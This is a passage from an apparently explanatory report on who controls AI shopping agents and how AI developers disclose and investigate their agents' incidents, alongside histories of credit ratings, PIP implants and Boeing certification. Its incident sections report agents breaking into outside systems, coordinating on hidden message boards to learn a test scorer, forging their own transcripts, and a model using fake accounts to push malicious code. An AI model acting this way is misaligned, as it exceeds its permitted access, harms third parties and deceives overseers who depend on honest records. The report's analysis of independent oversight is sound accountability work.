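Courts and regulators in the US and Europe accepted that Apple could check apps for safety, but they objected to rules that went further, especially those that kept customers from learning about cheaper offers. As these cases also show, correcting such rules is slow, and a start-up selling shopping agents could run out of money long before a court decided whether a platform had treated it fairly.

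### Amazon, Perplexity and Meta

The first major court case over shopping agents concerns Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in assistant can find and buy products. When a customer asks it to shop on Amazon, the assistant sends screenshots of the browser to Perplexity's servers. The servers return instructions for the next step, and the customer's own browser sends the request to Amazon.

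Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not welcome in the store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to send an identifying label that would have let Amazon recognise and block Comet's agent. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. The appeals court put the order on hold about a week later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), so it never took effect.

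On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the order. The hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges reasoned that "whoever" means a person and the assistant is a tool, so the customer was the one accessing Amazon. They also worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser. The court wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). It rejected a further request from Amazon on 10 September.

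The decision is narrow. It depended on the finding that Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, so a court could rule differently on an agent that runs in its maker's data centre. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges: "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." A footnote in the decision leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service for customers.

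Amazon soon relied on those terms. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's new personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*.

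Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. In an earlier case about copying public LinkedIn profiles, the Ninth Circuit sided with the data company hiQ on the hacking law. A lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction.

#### Security or advertising

Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Any shop could reasonably make those complaints. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent has "no visibility" into passwords or payment methods, and that these go into secure storage. Both accounts may be accurate, since Meta could hold a password that its model never sees. But Amazon still can't check from outside whether Meta's storage is safe.

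Amazon also has a financial reason to keep agents out. It earned $68 billion from advertising last year, about a tenth of its revenue (TechSpot, *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent*, 2026). An agent looking for the cheapest suitable product has little use for a sponsored listing. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon was trying to stifle competition to promote its own AI tools and show users more ads (Atkins, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*, 2026). Amazon denies that lost advertising is its main concern and says agents make the shopping experience worse. It also argues that it has to filter out ad views by agents before charging advertisers. Filtering is a real cost, but the need for it also confirms that agents threaten the advertising business.

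Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and confine them to the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that obeyed both rules couldn't log in to a customer's account to buy anything, which makes the demand for identification less reasonable than it first appears. Perplexity's refusal to identify its assistant made it harder for Amazon to trace fraud, but Amazon would have blocked the assistant if Perplexity had identified it.

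Amazon's spokesperson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, saying that such apps should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. Amazon has its own shopping agent, "Buy for Me", which purchases goods from other retailers' websites. In early 2026, some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products without asking, and Amazon replied that they could opt out. This is consistent with respecting a refusal, but it leaves retailers to discover the listings themselves and then opt out.

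No ruling so far has decided whether Amazon blocks agents to favour its own. A competition authority could test for favouritism at a checkpoint by placing identical orders through the platform's agent and a rival that follows the same rules. If each agent placed 200 orders, the pass rates in the earlier example would result in about two refusals for one agent and 20 for the other.

### Lock-in, sudden rule changes and outages

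A checkpoint operator with no agent of its own to favour can still harm customers through lock-in, by becoming hard to leave. Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* (2026) gives a price of $15 per user per month, which covers all the agents acting for that user. A firm with 2,000 licensed staff would pay $360,000 a year however many agents they ran, but each added agent would make it harder for the firm to move.

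Suppose the firm has 500 agents, and moving each to another registry takes three hours of work at $100 an hour, or $150,000 in total. A competitor charging $12 would save the firm $72,000 a year, so the move would pay for itself in just over two years. Microsoft could therefore charge somewhat more than a competitor without losing the customer. Otsuka and colleagues found that credentials are incompatible across vendors, which makes switching harder because trading partners may also have to learn to recognise the new identities.

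Platforms can also change their rules faster than anyone can challenge them. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 15 January 2026 companies could no longer use WhatsApp's business service to offer general-purpose AI assistants. Meta's own assistant stayed in the app. In December, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the terms in Italy while it investigated, and the European Commission opened its own case. The companies offering assistants could turn to a regulator because their complaint concerned a huge platform and a class of competitors. A small developer whose agent drops off a list by mistake may have only a support form. The Digital Markets Act is a better model because it requires gatekeepers to publish fair conditions of access for app stores and provide a way to settle disputes.

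Outages are a separate risk that requires no bad motive. On 18 November 2025, a faulty file in Cloudflare's bot-management system, which sorts human visitors from automated ones, grew too large for the software that read it. The software crashed, and many websites, including ChatGPT, became unreachable for several hours. In such an outage, human buyers could telephone a supplier, but a company that has handed its purchasing to agents may have nobody ready to call, and the same outage may have stopped its suppliers' agents.

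Operators have to choose in advance what happens when a checkpoint breaks. Letting all agents through keeps trade going but gives attackers an opening. Blocking them all is safer for payments, where a mistake may be hard to reverse, but needlessly disrupts an agent that is only reading a catalogue. A second supplier helps only if the shop also accepts its identities and it doesn't depend on the same network as the first.

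### Where the platforms' defence holds

Central control helps stop fraud. If a thief copies an agent's key, one operator can cancel it within minutes everywhere its system reaches, while hundreds of separate shops would each have to learn of the theft. A card network can also notice that the same agent is making odd purchases in 30 shops, even if no single shop would see anything unusual. Microsoft (2026) warns that without central visibility, agents inside a company could become "shadow IT", meaning systems that staff use without the IT department's knowledge.

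The history of bank cards supports this argument. American cards kept their insecure magnetic stripes for years after other countries had adopted chips, and Shikiar notes that US card fraud losses had passed $16 billion by 2014. The card networks then used their control of the system to impose a rule that, from October 2015, generally put the loss from a counterfeit card on whichever side, shop or bank, had failed to adopt chips. Visa later reported that counterfeit fraud had fallen by more than three-quarters at shops that had switched. Shops had little say and had to buy new terminals, but the rule solved a problem that voluntary adoption had not.

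That rule applied to every bank and shop, and anyone could see whether fraud fell. The security argument is much weaker for a rule that affects only competitors, or whose results the operator keeps secret. Security concerns can justify making an agent identify itself, limiting how fast it sends requests and asking the customer to confirm a large order, but they can't by themselves justify excluding an agent that accepts all of these conditions.

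Forcing platforms to admit every agent wouldn't necessarily protect customers either. Stanford HAI, a university research institute, warns in its August 2026 brief *Designing Loyalty* that developers may steer agents to serve the developers' interests instead of the user's, and that no rule or standard method makes developers disclose such conflicts. A shopping agent that takes secret commissions from sellers could be worse for the furniture maker than a marketplace full of labelled advertisements. The brief proposes a legal duty of loyalty for companies that make and deploy consumer agents, especially in areas such as finance and health. The duty would cover a platform's own agent as well as its rivals'.

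The legal scholar Eric Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy's post, doubts there is an easy answer. Website owners need the power to refuse visitors to fend off attacks, but Goldman expects them to claim more power than they need. If courts enforce every refusal, ordinary people could break a contract by using the wrong browser, but without any enforcement a shop would lose control over who uses its systems and how.

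### What open protocols leave with the operator

An open protocol removes some of these problems. Any shop can check a signature made under a published standard without buying software from the company that wrote the standard. A developer can build one agent for many shops, and a new traffic filter can compete with Cloudflare by reading the same signatures. If credentials work in several registries, leaving one becomes easier.

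The most mature technology is the least relevant to gatekeeping. Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards, regulations and guides and judged only one ready for production, a pair of related methods for identifying running software. These methods identify the program making a request but don't determine what it is allowed to do.

Publishing a protocol such as MCP as an open standard also doesn't settle who controls its next version or oblige anyone to admit the agents that follow it. The operator still decides which keys to trust, what to charge and when to withdraw approval. Under the terms that Cooley describes, the furniture maker's agent couldn't log in to Amazon even with a valid signature, a mandate for 400 hinges and a registered card token.

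## Companies that investigate and report on their own agents

Suppose the furniture maker's agent passes every checkpoint and then orders 40,000 hinges instead of 400. The hinge supplier has a copy of the order, and the furniture maker has a copy of the instruction it gave the agent. If the agent's developer is at fault, the best evidence is the transcript, which records what the agent read, how it reasoned and what it did, but the developer may be the only one who has it.

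The developer can limit what others learn without lying. It can delete transcripts after 30 days, so they are gone if someone complains on day 31. It also decides what counts as an incident. If its agents overspent on 20 orders last year and customers lost money on three of them, it could report 20 incidents or three, depending on its definition. If it asks an outside reviewer to explain one of these orders, the reviewer may have no mandate to ask why an alarm failed to stop it. And if the developer can remove trade secrets from the reviewer's report, it may decide that the alarm's design is a trade secret.

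OpenAI and Anthropic both faced decisions like these in 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' computers.

### OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The details became public in stages. At the end of July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's short one. OpenAI later told the Black Hat security conference that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards since May and had kept compromising OpenAI's own systems after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

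OpenAI's full technical report, published on 26 August, revealed that a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, before the attack, and that on-call staff had decided not to stop the test. The agents had also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another, unnamed service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

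Hugging Face could publish its own account because it had its own logs. It counted about 17,600 actions by the agents and later corrected what it had said about how long the attack lasted, as *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains. A victim's logs are a useful check on the developer, but they cover only what reached the victim, so Hugging Face could not have discovered the June alert from its own logs.

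#### Six days at OpenAI's offices

OpenAI also let three outsiders work at the company for six days. Two were staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third was a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had communicated on a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

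The original plan was for a single visit of two days. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, and their evidence improved greatly.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could establish |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too little for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 | Most of the attack was missing from them |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | These covered over 90% of activity on the message board |

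Wijk and colleagues discovered the gap by picking messages at random and looking for the agents that had written them. They could find the agents behind only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the exercise on a larger scale and estimated that the 285 transcripts held roughly 30% of the activity. If an agent did something serious in two transcripts and a reviewer received a random 30% of the total, the reviewer would have a 49% chance of seeing neither.

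OpenAI's staff made the early selection by searching for known signs of the intrusion. This was a sensible way to find relevant material quickly, but a poor way to find behaviour that nobody expected. The final set followed a simpler rule and included test transcripts from the relevant days that mentioned the message board.

On the third visit, the investigators also learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious experiments, but could not rule out more convincing forgeries. A developer could therefore hand over every transcript in good faith and still give a reviewer some false evidence.

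#### What the agreement left out

OpenAI set the dates of the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and how training had produced the behaviour. The alert of 27 June fell within the dates, but whether staff should have stopped the test was excluded as a question about safeguards. Investigators could therefore learn a good deal about what the agents did but much less about how well OpenAI had controlled them.

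Wijk and colleagues could not question the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just attacked another company, but it also stopped anyone from testing what the model would have done in other circumstances.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident they would have detected any.

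OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they noted in the text. They also acknowledged that they had worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stood by their findings.

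METR took no fee from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000. Taking no fee avoids the usual issuer-pays problem, but METR still depends on companies for access and could lose future access if it offends them.

### The breach that Australia learned about in September

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

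A delay like this can harm the victim even if the breach itself did little damage. If a portal keeps access logs for 60 days, a victim warned after three months can no longer check the developer's account against them. Until it is warned, the victim also can't close the hole or alert anyone affected. A developer may report late because it failed to notice the breach or because it noticed and waited, and the evidence that would distinguish the two is mostly in the developer's own alerts and messages.

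By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

### Anthropic's missing incident

On 30 July Anthropic reported that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in a testing company's environment had left them connected.

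In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the original search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) disclosed the error in September and reported a new search of about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of these for review by Claude, which found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

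The new search is reassuring, but finding four known incidents is a weak test of it. A search with an independent 80% chance of catching each incident would still find all four 41% of the time. Anthropic also knew what the four looked like when it designed the search. The episode is better evidence for outside review, because METR's request for records exposed the mistake before METR had investigated anything.

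Anthropic's explanation changed as well. By the end of August the company blamed "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The alignment issues, which were faults in the models' own behavior, were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* argues that this contradicts the July explanation. The later explanation is more believable because it is more embarrassing for a company that sells the models, but anyone who read only the July post would have missed it.

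On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing. The model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. The institute could dispute the company's interpretation because it had run the tests itself.

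### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes general assessments of the danger from its models. Its *Risk Report* (2026) covers risks including misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report raised the rating of that risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

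In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, so their argument weakens as models become more capable.

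Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider with only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

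Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was reviewing the draft, which counts in the company's favour. But the right to veto still affects what readers can infer from published reviews, because they never see the ones a company has blocked. Issuers of structured finance had the same advantage when they could keep an unwelcome credit rating private.

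#### More access, less to publish

The October review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. METR had much wider access for two further publications, released on 5 November, about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

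The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a legitimate concern because details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors. METR had the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

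The reviewers knew more in November than in October, but readers had to take more on trust because they couldn't check METR's judgement against the evidence Anthropic had removed.

### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

Outside reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, partly to learn how the company had put together the data the reviewers were using.

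On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

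Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a genuine rule in a way that frightens other staff into silence. To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy at the time and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. OpenAI holds most of this evidence, although METR presumably has copies of whatever it received.

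Giving staff clear permission to share information would prevent some of these disputes. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the cybersecurity incidents allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators, so they don't have to guess whether they could be fired for answering a question.

### What the companies revealed voluntarily

The companies could have disclosed much less. OpenAI gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and described failures that outsiders had little chance of finding. In its 186-page August report, Anthropic admitted to an eleven-month gap in one of its safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing information it didn't have to, and the items he discusses include unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Earlier in the year, Anthropic,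 Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot risk assessment, described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Outside criticism has also had some effect. In May, METR (2026) published its finding that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

When a company discloses incidents that embarrass it, the disclosure is good evidence that those incidents happened. If Anthropic reports four break-ins, there were almost certainly at least four. Such disclosures are poor evidence that nothing else happened, and they don't show which company is safer. Suppose one developer has 100 incidents and finds ten of them, while another has 30 and finds 20. If both publish everything they know, the second appears twice as dangerous, although it had fewer incidents and found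 a larger share of them. Customers and regulators who rely on such counts would punish the more careful company.

A company that discloses voluntarily can stop. It is most likely to stop when a disclosure would seriously harm its business, for instance just before a product launch, and those are often the cases outsiders most need to know about.

### What an independent check would require

METR has called for companies to log misbehaviour by agents systematically and to allow independent investigation of the worst cases, The Decoder reported after the Hugging Face break-in. Such an investigation would be a real check on the company only if the investigator had complete logs, secure access and freedom to publish.

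Complete logs would include records from before and after the incident, and the investigator would choose how to search them. Tracing a random sample of messages, as Wijk and colleagues did, is an easy way to find out whether a company has handed over everything. Because agents can falsify transcripts, the investigator would also need records from systems that the agents couldn't alter, such as a victim's server logs. Depositing copies with a third party would make later deletion harder.

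Secure access means the company can't end the investigation when it becomes uncomfortable. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the break-ins ran for eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. In October, after signing the White House accord on outside evaluation, Anthropic also started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

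Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that the research centre it works from also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The comparison fails on the question of authority, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. Social ties are a less serious objection when reviewers publish findings as critical as those of October, but readers can't tell what a reviewer with weaker ties would have added.

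Evaluators now have more freedom to publish. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto what the six embedded METR evaluators publish. But the November assessment showed that a company without a veto can still remove most of the important evidence. Some redaction is necessary to protect security and personal data, but an investigator could still insist on disclosing each removal and its effect on the findings, and on having someone other than the company decide disputed cases.

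Few ordinary disputes will get this kind of attention, since nobody will send three researchers to a developer's offices for six days over a disputed order of hinges. The supplier's best protection is to keep its own copy of every message from the agent. It can use those messages to prove what the agent ordered, but not whether the developer already knew that its agents sometimes added two zeros.

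## What happens when governments rely on private certifiers

Customers who lose faith in a certificate can stop asking for it, but if a law requires the certificate, companies must keep buying it even when nobody believes it any more. The American legal scholar Frank Partnoy calls the value that a private opinion gains from such a requirement a "regulatory licence". The opinion then works like a permit, which is equally useful to its holder whether or not the judgement behind it is sound.

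### Credit ratings as permits

Partnoy developed the idea in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) to explain why rating agencies were prospering even though their ratings tended to lag behind information that investors could already see in bond prices. Partnoy argued that issuers were paying for access to investors whom the law steered towards highly rated bonds.

The first of these rules dates from 1931, when the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks value bonds rated BBB or better at their purchase price. Banks had to value lower-rated bonds at their market price, which had fallen in the Depression. Five years later regulators barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds, but it counted only ratings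 from agencies it recognised. It first recognised Moody's, S&P and Fitch and later added four more, but by 2000 mergers had left only the original three.

A regulatory licence weakens a rater's incentive to be honest, because less of its future business depends on its reputation. In the earlier example, a lenient rating brings in $1 million but carries a 5% chance of losing $40 million in business. The expected loss is $2 million, so honesty is more profitable. If $30 million of that business comes from customers who are legally required to buy a rating, the rater keeps it after a scandal. Only $10 million is then at risk, so the expected loss falls to $0.5 million and leniency becomes profitable.

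The agencies' experience after Enron fits this account. All three rated the energy company investment grade until four days before it went bankrupt in December 2001, and none lost its recognition. It is harder to say how much of a rating's value comes from the law. Bond prices often fall after a downgrade, which may mean that investors learned something from it or that rules forced some of them to sell.

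The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and find other ways to measure risk. The SEC took until 2014 to change the rule for brokers and until 2015 to change the main rule for money market funds. State insurance regulators, who had begun to look for alternatives before the Act, hired the investment firms PIMCO and BlackRock to estimate losses on mortgage securities. The regulators still relied on a private opinion, but they now chose who gave it. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (2017), Partnoy argued that heavy reliance on ratings had continued after the reform. Many investment funds' guidelines, for example, still referred to them.

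Dodd-Frank also tried to make the agencies liable for their mistakes. It ended an exemption that protected them from being sued as experts when an issuer quoted their ratings in a prospectus. In July 2010 the agencies responded by refusing to let issuers quote their ratings. SEC rules required a rating in the prospectuses of many bonds backed by loans, so Ford's finance company could not go ahead with a planned bond sale. The SEC stopped enforcing the requirement within days. It could not easily punish the agencies while the market still needed their ratings.

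### The breast implants that TÜV Rheinland approved

A manufacturer of breast implants can't sell them in the EU without approval from a notified body, a company that a national government has authorised to assess products. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the French company that hid its industrial silicone from inspectors, chose TÜV Rheinland of Germany. Between 1998 and 2008 TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always by appointment. It never tested an implant or examined PIP's business records.

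French government inspectors found the industrial silicone in March 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures. By then several hundred thousand women worldwide had PIP implants. American government inspectors had visited the factory in 2000 to look at a different, saline-filled implant, and found at least 11 departures from good manufacturing practice.

A French criminal court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013, and TÜV Rheinland took part in that trial as a victim. The courts took much longer to settle whether it also owed the patients compensation. A commercial court in Toulon held it liable in 2013, an appeal court reversed the decision in 2015, and France's highest court set aside the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris appeal court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. An important part of the case against it was that PIP had bought far too little approved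 gel for the number of implants it sold, which an auditor could have discovered by comparing the two totals.

In 2017, in a German patient's case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a notified body, as these certifiers are called, had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test products or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might be defective. This gave certifiers an incentive to check less, since they would then be less likely to find evidence that obliged them to investigate further. The court left compensation to national law. The patient lost in Germany, although Germany's highest civil court held in 2020 that a notified body could in principle owe patients damages.

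The official inquiries mostly concerned public authorities. In Britain, a 2012 review by the health minister Earl Howe blamed deliberate fraud by PIP and found that the British regulator had acted reasonably on the evidence it had. The review did not set out to judge TÜV Rheinland. In France, the health ministry's inspectorate criticised the French regulator for reacting slowly to reports of ruptures. The EU has since required notified bodies to visit medical device manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. Such visits would have made PIP's concealment harder, but a company could still expect years between them.

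### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some employees of aircraft manufacturers to check their employer's aircraft on the agency's behalf, while the manufacturer pays and manages them. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees had this role, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. For the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

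Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from one sensor activated software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Key FAA staff did not know how powerful the software had become.

| Inquiry | What it blamed | What it did not blame |
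|---|---|---|
| Indonesian accident investigators, October 2019 | Boeing's assumptions about pilots, reliance on one sensor, a badly calibrated part, maintenance and crew errors | Delegation was not among the nine contributing factors |
| Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of international regulators, October 2019 | Poor flow of information to the FAA and signs of undue pressure on Boeing's FAA representatives | Delegation as such |
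| Special Committee of the US Transportation Department, January 2020 | Little, though it recommended improvements | Delegation, which it judged effective |
| House Transportation Committee majority, September 2020 | Pressure to save time and money, concealment by Boeing, conflicts of interest and weak FAA oversight | Any single employee or decision |

The House report provides the most direct evidence of a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the FAA representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey does not show that pressure caused any particular error in MCAS. The Special Committee also defended delegation with good reason, because the FAA would have needed many more engineers with the same specialist knowledge to do all the work itself.

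Some of the deception happened outside the delegated system. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the government employees at the FAA who decided how much training airlines had to give. A public inspector who depends on the company for information can be misled too, so taking work back from a private certifier solves only part of the problem.

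Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in December 2020. The FAA now approves each representative, and a manufacturer can face penalties for interfering with one. The FAA had also taken over the final check on each new 737 MAX in 2019. In September 2025 it began sharing that task with Boeing. They issue certificates in alternate weeks, so the FAA can compare its own results with Boeing's.

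### Six companies sign the White House accord

Delegation in medicine and aviation grew out of binding laws, whereas the American plan for outside audits of AI developers began as a promise. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page, deliberately light-touch pact.

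The signed text promises "four layers of controls and audits", set out in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026):

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and are meant to keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
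3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the other three groups and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The auditor in the third layer checks only whether the developer's monitor works as the developer intended. Suppose a developer intends its monitor to check one in every hundred agent sessions for signs of hacking. If the monitor does so reliably, the auditor can report that it is operating as intended, even though nobody looks at the other 99 sessions. The text gives the auditor no standard for judging whether the developer's intentions were adequate. The auditor's reports go to the board committee, and the text does not guarantee that customers or a public authority will see them.

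*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken public promise as deception, as it did when TRUSTe missed yearly checks it had promised. But Trump did not mention the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of the models, and a vague promise is harder to break than a specific one like TRUSTe's.

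Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards, and wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did that without adding definitions, any firm that could call itself an independent auditor would have a regulatory licence.

In early December the six companies agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

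| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for their own standards. Starting early could help if the auditors criticise the draft standards, but an auditor that helps to write a standard would later be reviewing its own work. The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline.

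The federal government's own framework for vetting the most capable models before release is also voluntary. In August, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the White House had decided to share the framework only with participating companies. A coalition letter from the advocacy group ARI (2026) urged Trump to publish it. Publication would let outsiders compare it with whatever standards the auditors use.

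### What audit firms want from the accord

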